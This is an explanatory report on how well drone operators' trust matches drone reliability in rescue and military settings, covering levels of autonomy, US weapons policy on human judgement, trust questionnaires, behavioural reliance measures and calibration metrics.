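# Operator trust in autonomous drones: how well it matches reliability, and how much autonomy responders and soldiers accept

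## What does it mean for trust in a drone to be calibrated?

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call an operator's trust in a drone calibrated when it matches how well the drone actually performs in the current conditions. An operator may fly the drone, supervise it, or only act on what it reports. Some drones, which are aircraft with no one on board, fly only under a pilot's remote control, while others navigate, search or pick out targets with their own software. The more the software does, the more operators have to judge how far to depend on it. Fire brigades, rescue services, police forces and armies all use drones.

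Suppose a mountain rescue team is using a drone with a thermal camera to look for a missing walker. After twelve minutes over a wooded slope, the screen shows "no person found". The team leader has eight people and two hours of daylight, and must decide whether to search the slope on foot anyway. Now suppose a soldier is watching the feed from an armed drone. Its software has drawn a box around a pickup truck and proposed it as a target, and the soldier has perhaps ten seconds to approve or refuse.

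Both scenes are close to practice. In *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, Li, Katsiuba and colleagues (2024) took a pair of drones for scouting, evacuation and rescue into two real firefighting exercises. They note that one of the main difficulties in large fires is working out how many people are hurt and where they are.

### Trust, and what the drone deserves

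The usual definition of trust comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that most later work on the subject cites. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. The definition fits the team leader's situation, because the leader cannot see under the trees and the walker could die because of a mistake. Nobody who uses a complicated machine understands it completely, and Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on it where their understanding falls short.

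Parnell, Fischer and colleagues interviewed six drone operators for *Trustworthy UAV relationships*. They follow the engineer Thomas Sheridan in defining trust as a person's subjective judgement and trustworthiness as an objective measure of the automation. The two can easily differ with a drone because the operator is not on board. Sights and sounds that would warn a pilot in the aircraft never reach the operator, and commands reach the drone late. The operator has to trust the aircraft, the radio link and the information sent over it.

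Much of a drone's trustworthiness is its reliability, which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The conditions matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the team leader thinks there is a 50% chance that the walker is on the slope. Over open ground the drone detects 90% of people, and it never reports a person who isn't there. If *p* is the chance before the search that the walker is there and *d* is the share of people the drone detects, the chance that remains after the drone reports "no person found" is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*), or about 9%. Under dense trees the drone detects only 40% of people, so the same report leaves a chance of nearly 38%.

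For a soldier, how much to trust the software depends on how common military targets are where it is used. If software flags 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones, 95% of its proposals will be correct on a supply road where half the trucks are military. In a town where one truck in twenty is military, half its proposals will be wrong. A soldier who learned on the road to approve every proposal would be making a serious mistake in the town, and the figure "95% accurate" on a data sheet would not reveal it.

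Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust means trusting it less. If the team on the slope overtrusts the drone, it moves on to the next valley while the walker lies under the trees behind them. If the team undertrusts it, eight people spend the last of the light re-searching open ground that the drone had already searched well. A soldier who overtrusts the drone can kill a family in a pickup. One who undertrusts it lets an armed truck drive on towards other soldiers, or keeps rechecking a sound proposal until the chance to act has gone.

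### Trust is not the same as reliance

All of these harms result from what people do, which their attitudes alone do not determine. Reliance is leaving a task to the system, as the team leader does by striking the slope off the list. Compliance is acting on a prompt, alarm or recommendation, as the soldier does by approving the truck. Delegation is giving the drone a job without any prompt from it to do so.

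Lee and See call it misuse to rely on automation that isn't reliable enough to justify it, and disuse to reject automation that could have helped. They add that in practice people often rely on automation to a degree. The team leader might send two people into the thickest trees and the other six elsewhere, which is a reasonable response to a 38% chance. Automation bias is a kind of misuse. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contrary evidence is available. An example is a soldier who can see children's bicycles in the back of the truck but approves because the box is red.

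Operators' trust in a drone may not match their reliance on it. A team leader who thinks the drone is useless may still rely on it instead of searching a slope on foot, because eight people cannot walk everywhere. A soldier may trust the software entirely but still check each truck by eye because orders require it. Questionnaires measure the trust operators report, logs of their actions measure reliance, and tests of the drone measure its reliability. Calibration compares the operator's trust with the drone's reliability, so a study that measures only the operator cannot show whether trust was too high or too low.

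Lee and See also ask whether a person's trust changes as the system's capability changes, and whether they trust the right component at the right time. For example, a team leader might reasonably trust a drone's navigation completely, its person detector a good deal over grass, and the same detector very little over forest. People do not always make such distinctions. Parnell and colleagues describe a "pull-down effect", in which one faulty component lowers an operator's reliance on the whole system, so one bad camera could lead a team to stop using the good ones. They cite evidence of the effect from a realistic study with several drones.

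### Where an operator's trust comes from

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, in a 2015 review of experiments on trust in automation, sorted its sources into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting readiness to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on conditions such as the difficulty of the task, the risk, the workload, and the operator's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what the operator has heard or seen of such systems beforehand and from how this one performs in use. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, singled out their framework as the most detailed on how the field of use may affect trust. The layers help explain why two operators with the same drone and the same record of hits and misses can trust it differently. Only learned trust depends directly on the drone's performance,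 so the trust of an operator who is tired or likes gadgets can be badly calibrated before the drone takes off.

### Levels of autonomy

How much trust an operator needs depends on how much the drone does without a person, which is its level of autonomy. Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the classic scale in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the form that later papers usually repeat, it runs as follows:

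1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
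10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

The soldier's drone is at step 5. Changing one line of its software, so that it attacks after ten seconds unless the soldier refuses, would move it to step 6. The screen would look almost the same, but if the soldier were distracted, the drone would destroy a truck that it would have let go at step 5.

The rescue drone is harder to place on the scale because it has given the team leader no orders but has examined thousands of images and discarded them all. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. On that account, the rescue drone has high autonomy in sensing and analysis and almost none in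 decision. The leader is free to decide what to do but relies on the drone's analysis, in which the leader had no part.

Other scales measure different things. Li and colleagues mention a 2015 scale with three levels (motor, reactive and cognitive autonomy) and a 2020 scale with six, where a drone at the top level can navigate to a destination by vision alone. That drone could still need a person's permission to do anything on arrival. So calling a drone "fully autonomous" means little unless the writer specifies the scale and the function.

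Soldiers, lawyers and survey writers mostly use a simpler vocabulary. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the system's actions or supervises it. The same aircraft can search for the walker in all three ways.

With the operator in the loop, the software suggests a flight path and the operator accepts it. When the camera picks up a warm shape, the drone hovers. The operator looks at the picture and either sends the drone down for a closer view or dismisses the shape as a deer. The slope stays on the list of areas to search until the operator marks it as searched.

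When the operator is on the loop, the drone plots its own path, drops down to inspect warm shapes, marks slopes as searched and moves on. The operator watches the map and can call the drone back at any time. If the operator does nothing, the drone keeps searching and its errors go uncorrected.

When the team is out of the loop, it draws a boundary on a map and launches the drone. The drone crosses a ridge and loses its radio link, so nobody can correct it while it searches. It drops a blanket and a radio beside anyone it finds, then returns with a list of the slopes it has ruled out.

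In the soldier's mission, a soldier who is in the loop approves each truck before the drone attacks it. If the soldier is on the loop, the drone selects and attacks trucks unless the soldier stops it. If the soldier is out of the loop, the drone attacks whatever fits its target description inside a set area.

### What US policy requires of human judgement

For weapons, the main American text is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. Its central rule is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to send the weapon, which can then operate on its own. The rule does not require manual control of the weapon or a human in the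 loop.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank the candidates and steer the final approach. Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets with no further input. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can halt before it does unacceptable damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) equates full autonomy with "out of the loop" and the supervised kind with "on the loop", which leaves the semi-autonomous class as the closest to "in the loop". An operator who picks out a particular formation of tanks has selected a target, but naming a model of tank does not count as selecting one, so a drone that searches for that model by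 itself is autonomous.

Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or other drones against objects rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and Lawfare calls the belief that the directive prohibits certain weapons a widespread misperception.

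One passage comes close to requiring calibrated trust, though it doesn't use the word "calibrated". It requires the armed services to train operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions, including enemy interference.

The wording may have changed since 2023. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement of human judgement. That reading looks too strong, since the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as policy in March. In June the White House gave the defense secretary (now called the Secretary of War) 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and it is uncertain whether a new edition has replaced the old one. A bill described in Arms Control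 Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* would also spell out the vague phrase and require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it chose its targets.

### Permitted, possible and accepted

Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have software that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. Under the American definitions, such a drone is still semi-autonomous if a person chose the target. No international treaty specifically covers drones that fall outside that definition. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* records that over 70 states backed a binding standard of human control at talks in March 2026. In November, however, governments extended work on the rules by two years, and those rules may not be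 binding.

Official plans differ from current practice too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported in June 2026 that revised US targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true because the doctrine concerns future systems and the official was describing current practice, but a soldier answering a survey about "autonomous drones" could have either arrangement in mind.

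Neither the law nor the technology determines how much autonomy operators will accept. The Pentagon directive's requirement for human judgement does not apply to unarmed aircraft such as rescue drones, and the drones in the Swiss exercises could already explore a scene faster than a crew without them. Li and colleagues still concluded that people should supervise the drones' decisions.

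## How is an operator's trust measured?

Researchers usually measure an operator's trust in a drone with a questionnaire. The operator rates a list of statements, and the ratings add up to a trust score. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Kohn and colleagues counted 30 questionnaires on trust in technology in a 2021 review, but found that researchers mostly wrote their own questions, often just one. The best-known questionnaires cover automation or robots in general, so a firefighter with a search drone may have to answer the same questions as a student with a simulated alarm.

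Researchers ask about an operator's propensity to trust, meaning a general readiness to trust machines, before the operator has used the drone. They ask again after a flight or an exercise to measure how far the operator trusts that particular drone.

### The twelve-item checklist

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) proposed the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which became the most widely used trust questionnaire. A journal published the checklist in 2000. The operator rates 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that its actions will do harm. The other seven express trust, for example that the system is dependable or that the operator is familiar with it. To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust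 ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and add up all 12 ratings.

Jian and colleagues wanted to base their questions on what people mean by the word "trust", whereas earlier researchers had written theirs from theory. They asked seven graduate students of English or linguistics which words had to do with trust, and ended up with a list of 96. Another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Then 30 students each compared 30 of the words in pairs, 435 in all, and rated how similar they were. Only ten of those 30 students had trust in machines in mind; the rest thought of trust between people or trust in general. Jian and colleagues grouped the words that the ten had judged alike and wrote a statement for each group. The statement that the system is reliable was written for a group that also included honesty, friendship and love.

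The students judged words, and nobody rated a machine they had used. Jian and colleagues acknowledged this and called the checklist a proposal. They described how to validate it by letting a system get worse and checking whether people both use it less and rate it lower.

In the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, the checklist scores 46 out of 100 for the quality of its development. The database's reviewers objected that the original article doesn't define trust and reports no test of reliability (here, whether the items give consistent answers) or validity (whether they measure trust). It is also unclear whether anyone had tested the finished statements, rather than just the words they were based on. These objections concern the original article, and later work could answer them.

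A thorough validation, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, came a quarter of a century later. In it, 540 Americans recruited online each read a short scenario about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant, or an app for medical diagnosis or booking flights. In some versions the system performed well or treated its users fairly, and in others it didn't. Average trust scores for the good and bad versions differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, a very large gap. Together, the trust score, the version people had read and a few personal characteristics explained more than 70% of the variation in their stated willingness to use the system.

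The same researchers cut the 12-item checklist to three statements: the person is confident in the system, the system is reliable, and the person can trust it. They compared the two versions with another 362 people, and the short one predicted intentions about as well as the full one. The short version would also be more practical for a drone pilot to complete between flights.

Participants in these four studies read about a system rather than using one. They rated their trust in it and said in the same sitting whether they would follow its advice. Someone who has just rated a system highly will probably not say they would ignore its advice. The researchers acknowledge that people don't always do what they intend, and call for tests against real behaviour.

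### Percentages, understanding and propensity

Respondents to Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI estimate, for each item, what percentage of the time a robot will behave in a certain way, such as functioning successfully or giving appropriate information. The average of the answers is a trust score between 0% and 100%. Schaefer began with 172 items, cut them to 40 with the help of expert reviewers, and tested in two experiments whether the finished scale could detect changes in trust.

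Some of the scale's 40 items suit an armed drone rather well, including whether the robot can tell friend from foe and whether it keeps classified information secure. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) lists others that are harder to answer about any drone, such as "friendly", "conscious" and "lifelike". The database's reviewers gave the scale 31 out of 100, partly because the article they assessed included no statistical analysis of which items belong together. That article also describes a 14-item short form, but the reviewers could identify only 11 of the 14.

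Although the overall trust score is a percentage, it should not be compared directly with the drone's reliability, because it averages guesses about the drone's errors with opinions about its friendliness. If an operator gives a score of 70% to a drone that detects 70% of missing people, the matching numbers do not show that the operator trusts it the right amount. Researchers could check only individual items, such as how often the robot will malfunction, against test results.

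Heather Wojton and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, published the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) in 2020. People rate their agreement with nine statements on a seven-point scale. Four statements are about understanding, such as whether the person knows the system's limitations, and five are about performance, such as whether the system works consistently. Wojton and colleagues tested TOAST on one sample with military ties and one of civilians, and in both samples the answers grouped into understanding and performance.

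The understanding items are unusual. Porter and Fealing (2022) argue in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that people are likely to overtrust or undertrust a system unless they know both what it can do and how well it does it. A team leader who knows that the thermal camera works poorly under trees would score higher on understanding. A leader who is wrong about the camera but sure of it would score just as high, because the items record only what people claim to know.

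Propensity questionnaires are even shorter because they aren't about any particular machine. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) used one that Sarah Jessup and colleagues had adapted in 2019 from a questionnaire on technology in general. Respondents rate six statements from 1 to 5, one of which is roughly that it is a good idea to rely on automation for help. Jessup and colleagues found that asking about automation instead of technology in general gave more consistent answers and better predictions.

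### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Adding up the checklist's 12 ratings makes sense only if distrust is a lack of trust. Jian and colleagues thought it was. When students judged the words with machines in mind, the ratings for trust and distrust had an almost perfect negative correlation (−0.95).

Later researchers had people fill in the checklist about a system they had actually used, and got a different answer. In 2008, Randall Spain and colleagues had 60 students do a monitoring task with an automated aid, and found that the trust and distrust items formed two related but separate groups. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, confirmed this with 503 completed checklists from 91 people. They had taken part in six US Army experiments in which they looked for targets alongside an autonomous agent and supervised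 a vehicle, which is similar to what some drone operators do.

The two results are more compatible than they seem. "Trustworthy" and "sneaky" can be opposites in meaning, yet an operator may feel little trust or distrust toward a new drone. Suppose one operator has just unpacked the drone. She sees no sign of deceit or danger and gives all five distrust items a 1, but she has little reason for confidence yet and gives all seven trust items a 3. Another operator has flown the drone for a year. He gives the trust items a 5, but has seen enough odd behaviour to give the distrust items an average of nearly 4. Both can score 56 points out of 84, but they would probably behave quite differently when the drone does something strange.

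The two groups may instead result from wording, since all the distrust items are worded negatively and people may answer negative statements differently. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two groups and could not rule out this explanation. Until someone settles the matter, it seems safest to report trust and distrust separately as well as together. The three-item version doesn't allow this because all its items come from the trust group.

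Item order is another problem. Jian and colleagues printed the five distrust statements first, always in the same sequence, so an operator starts by considering whether the drone is deceptive and underhanded. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original version of the checklist skews towards positive ratings. A score above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that operators trust a drone. This bias affects comparisons between two drones less if everyone gets the same form. Porter and Fealing presented the TOAST items in random order, which at least stops one sequence from affecting everyone in the same way.

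People also fill in forms carelessly. Wright and colleagues excluded 101 of 604 checklists from their analysis. Some were incomplete or came from stand-ins for missing participants, but others had the same answer to all 12 items, contained contradictory answers, or were completed in less than six seconds.

Some questions on a trust questionnaire may make no sense to the person answering. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2021) let people mark questions as not applicable, and they did so for several questions about a robot in a fire evacuation. If one firefighter skips the questions about honesty and another answers them, their average scores are based on different questions and are harder to compare.

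### Questions for soldiers with armed machines

US Army researchers judged none of these questionnaires adequate for weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, and the Army's weapons developers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey took on the work on armed systems. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that the general items miss what is specific to trusting a weapon in battle. Most participants in the existing validation studies were civilians or young military personnel with little experience of operations, and none had to worry that the machine might shoot someone on their own side.

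The checklist's statement that the system "provides security" is ambiguous. An infantryman could take it to mean that the drone guards his flank, that its radio link is encrypted, or that having it nearby makes him feel safer.

Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote new questions with experts from the military academy at West Point, including a major and a sergeant first class. Soldiers had to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy", the Army's term for a soldier's assigned partner, and explain their choice. The questions covered life-and-death tasks: staying concealed, avoiding friendly fire, giving covering fire, watching the flanks, and carrying out an order to kill without constant supervision. Soldiers answered some questions on a scale from 1 to 5 and others with true or false or a few written words.

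The first version of the questionnaire didn't work very well. When the team analysed which answers went together, three of the four groups made sense: whether the machine functions and follows the plan, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust that pointed in the negative direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, and blamed a few confusing questions that asked two things at once. Comparing the drone with a comrade also doesn't show whether trust matches reliability, because a soldier can prefer a buddy's covering fire without indicating how often he expects the drone to fail.

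The questionnaire was one of several methods the team used. They collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events that ranged from a table-top war game to live fire. Eleven members of one platoon filled in trust questionnaires about an armed drone before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions. Researchers also lived alongside soldiers for a month with body cameras and audio recorders, and used the problems they saw to build a virtual battlefield with the same kind of terrain and controls. At a live-fire event, 18 soldiers in three groups dropped training rounds from three drones, which performed with differing success, until all three had broken.

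That last design is promising because the researchers know how well each group's drone performed and can compare that with the soldiers' trust. They were still analyzing the data when they published and reported no trust scores.

### Measuring what operators do

Researchers can also measure trust by logging what operators do instead of asking them. Ranes and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory work from a 2023 review of trust measures, which rated behavioural measures as the best suited to military medical aviation and recommended five. None of the five measures trust alone, because an operator can have other reasons for the same behaviour.

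| Measure | What the researcher records | On a search for a missing walker | A reason other than trust or distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Whether, or for how long, the operator leaves the task to the system | Minutes during which the drone follows its own search path | The operator is too busy to take over |
| Compliance | Whether the operator acts on a prompt or recommendation | The operator sends the drone lower after the software flags a warm shape | Orders require a check of every alert |
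| Delegation | Whether the operator hands over a task unprompted | The operator switches on automatic search | Flying by hand takes too much attention |
| Intervention | Whether the operator overrides the system | The operator turns the drone back to a slope it has marked as searched | A witness has just phoned in a sighting |
| Response time | How long the operator takes to act after an alert | Seconds before the operator opens the flagged image | Somebody is talking on the radio |

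Physiological measures have a similar weakness, because a racing heart or wide pupils show arousal, which Ranes and colleagues consider closer to stress than to trust.

Some experiments combine questions with logs. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), 51 people supervised a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across. Participants used a slider to set the width of the swarm's formation while also doing subtractions. A wider formation covered ground faster but was worse at confirming survivors. Before each session, participants filled in the short form of Schaefer's scale, which gave a starting value for their trust. During the session, they reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points, and the simulation paused if they reported nothing for 45 seconds.

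This tracks trust over time, which a questionnaire at the end would not. About a third of the participants lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, while 8% showed the opposite pattern. The software also logged each large change of the slider as an intervention. But a good supervisor has to adjust the width as conditions change, so frequent changes may reflect skill as much as distrust.

### Do trust scores predict use?

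If trust guides reliance, people with higher trust scores should use automation more. Ranes and colleagues tested this with 17 active-duty Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators used a computer with a joystick and mouse to monitor a system, handle communications, track a target and manage resources, all at the same time. They could switch on automation for any of these tasks whenever they liked, and a prompt suggested it if their performance dropped below a threshold. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two, in random order.

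The aviators filled in the propensity questionnaire before the first trial and the 12-item checklist after each one. The software logged how long they left the automation on (reliance), how often they switched it on after a prompt (compliance), and how often they switched it on without one (delegation).

The two questionnaires agreed, but the evidence for this is weak. Each extra point of propensity went with 1.38 more points on the checklist, with a p-value of 0.047. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real link, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The margin of error ranges from almost no link to one twice as strong as the estimate.

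Neither the propensity score nor the checklist score predicted what the aviators did. For the time they left the automation on, every p-value was above 0.48, so results like these would be unsurprising if there were no link. The scores also did not predict delegation (p = 0.74 for propensity and 0.99 for the checklist) or compliance (p = 0.72 and 0.39).

The task itself mattered much more. Aviators handed over resource management at least once in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Resource management and tracking need constant attention, so they are the obvious tasks to hand over when doing four at once. Aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt to switch on the automation when they rated their workload as high. They tended to leave it on longer when they had switched it on unprompted.

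The automation's reliability made no clear difference to how much the aviators used it. This could be poor calibration, since operators should presumably rely less on a 70% reliable system than on a 90% reliable one, which is wrong a third as often. Ranes and colleagues suggest instead that both versions were good enough to be worth using. That is plausible, because someone with four jobs may do any one of them worse than the 70% version would, and aviators who used the automation more did score higher, by about one point for every extra 10% of the time. The aviators may also not have noticed the difference. They had only two short trials with each version, and the researchers varied reliability by changing how quickly and accurately the automation responded, which is harder to notice than an outright blunder. The published results don't compare checklist scores at 70% and 90%, which would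 have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The aviators supervised desktop software rather than drones, with nobody at risk of injury and no aircraft out of sight. The sample was also small. If aviators' propensity to trust had a correlation of 0.3 with their use of automation, a respectable link by the standards of psychology, a study of 17 people would detect it only about one time in five. The results therefore count against a strong link between trust scores and use, but the study could easily have missed a modest one.

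Porter and Fealing found a similar result in a larger experiment. They had 294 people, recruited online, sort pictures of full cartridges from pictures of empty casings. In the scenario, the full ones would go to soldiers in combat. An automated helper was right either 90% or 60% of the time, and participants could earn a small bonus for good results. They first decided whether to use the helper picture by picture, and then for blocks of four pictures, with different penalties for mistakes. The number who chose to do a block by hand depended closely on the size of the penalty. Participants' TOAST scores at the end did not correlate with how much they had come to rely on the helper.

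These participants were civilians doing a toy task, and their trust scores partly reflected the helper's quality. People with the 60% helper reported less trust than expected, while those with the 90% helper reported about as much as expected. Still, trust scores did not match use in either of two quite different groups, professional aviators and online volunteers. These two results outweigh the 2025 validation of the checklist on this point, because that validation did not include observations of anyone using a system.

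How much trust drone pilots report in a survey is therefore poor evidence of whether they will leave the drone to search by itself. A flight log shows directly whether they did. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that judging whether people were right to rely on a machine also requires a record of whether it was correct each time they followed or rejected its advice.

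## How is the gap between perceived and actual reliability worked out?

Calibration error is the operator's estimate of a drone's reliability minus the drone's true reliability. Suppose a drone detects 60% of the people it flies over. An operator who expects it to detect 80% has an error of +20 percentage points, which is overtrust, and one who expects 40% has an error of −20 points, which is undertrust. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) makes the same comparison, treating trust as the user's estimate of the probability that the machine will do a task successfully.

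The gap can be calculated by subtraction only if both numbers measure the same thing. An operator can estimate how many of the next ten people in view the drone will detect, and testers can compare that estimate with the number it detects. A trust questionnaire score has no equivalent measure of the drone's performance. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that separately estimates a user's trust and an AI system's trustworthiness while the user works with the AI. In every recorded session, the test system reported undertrust before the first exchange because of its starting values.

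Operators' choices can also indicate the minimum size of the gap. Okamura and Yamada reason that people hand a task to a drone when they expect it to do better than they would. If an operator thinks she would get 75% of inspections right by hand but leaves them to the drone, she must expect the drone to get more than 75% right. If the drone is actually right only half the time, she is overestimating it by more than 25 percentage points. This reasoning fails if she had another motive, such as saving time.

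### Resolution and specificity

An average error can hide differences between conditions. In this example with invented numbers, researchers ask a fire brigade's drone pilot how often the drone will find a casualty and give the crew the right position, then test the drone in three conditions.

| Condition | Pilot's estimate | True reliability | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 70% | 90% | −20 points |
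| Smoke | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Signal loss | 50% | 30% | +20 points |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The pilot's estimate is right only for smoke, but the average error is zero because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Without the plus and minus signs, the average error is 13 points. The pilot would waste time rechecking the drone's work on a clear day and rely on it too much when the signal drops.

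Lee and See use the term resolution for how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They describe it in words and a diagram, but it can also be expressed as a ratio, the change in a person's estimate of reliability divided by the change in actual reliability. Between clear weather and signal loss, the drone's reliability falls by 60 points and the pilot's estimate falls by 20, so the ratio is one third. A ratio of 1 would mean that the estimate changes as much as reliability does, and a ratio of 0 that it doesn't change at all.

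Another pilot might estimate 80%, 50% and 20%. Her average error is worse, at −10 points, but her resolution is perfect. An instructor could correct her by telling her to expect a bit more of the drone, whereas the pilot in the table has to learn how smoke and signal loss affect it.

Lee and See also distinguish two kinds of specificity. Functional specificity is the extent to which trust reflects what each part or mode of a system can do, as when a team leader trusts a drone's navigation more than its person detector. Temporal specificity is the extent to which trust follows changes in reliability over time. If smoke drifts over the site for twenty minutes, a pilot with high temporal specificity trusts the drone less during those minutes, while one with low temporal specificity changes her mind only after weeks of bad results. The table cannot show this because the researchers told the pilot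 which condition to think about, whereas at a fire she would have to notice the change herself.

Okamura and Yamada tested how people respond when a drone's reliability changes, using a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. The drone was right 90% of the time in fine weather and 50% in a thunderstorm, and an on-screen indicator showed its reliability throughout. The 28 people in the comparison group chose to inspect by hand 15% of the time in fine weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet participants who inspected by hand in the storm were right 86% of the time. Automatic inspection was quicker and everyone had a time limit, which may explain part of the result. By the researchers' timings, however, people had time to do about 14 of the 22 inspections by hand.

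People who readily trust automation do not necessarily have poor resolution. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people with a strong general tendency to trust automation detected 53% of its failures, while the others detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

### Scoring decisions case by case

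Researchers can also check whether people followed the machine when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) distinguishes this appropriate reliance from calibrated trust, but notes that researchers measure both in much the same way, such as by counting how often people follow the machine's advice.

Such counts have a flaw: someone who agrees with the machine may have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer alone, look at the machine's advice, and answer again. This gives two measures, both between 0 and 1:

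- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person switched to correct advice ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person kept a correct answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Suppose an analyst labels 200 drone images as "person" or "empty", sees the software's labels, and then decides again. At first she and the software agree on 140 images, and both are right on 130 of them. On another 40, only the software is right, and she switches to its label on 28, so her relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 28/40, or 0.70. On the last 20, only she is right, and she keeps her answer on 8, so her relative self-reliance (RSR) is 8/20, or 0.40.

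She ends up with 166 correct labels (130 + 28 + 8), or 83%. She would have got 75% alone, but the software alone got 85%, so she would have done better to accept all of its labels. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the machine together do better than either would alone, so her reliance isn't appropriate by that standard.

A simple count of agreement would have made the analyst's reliance on the software look better than it was. The software was right on 170 images and her final answer agreed with it on 158 of them, or 93%, but she had already labelled 130 of those correctly on her own. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that ten used the simpler kind of count, ten used RAIR and RSR, and two scored all eight combinations of right and wrong across the first answer, the advice and the final answer. This last scheme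 has an advantage in a search because it includes the ten images that the analyst and the software both got wrong. RAIR and RSR leave these out, even though nobody would have any reason to look at them again.

Case-by-case scores can reveal differences that trust ratings miss. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) had 57 people with some experience of AI check 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the software's verdicts, another also had a dashboard explaining them, and the third could ask a chatbot about them.

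| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

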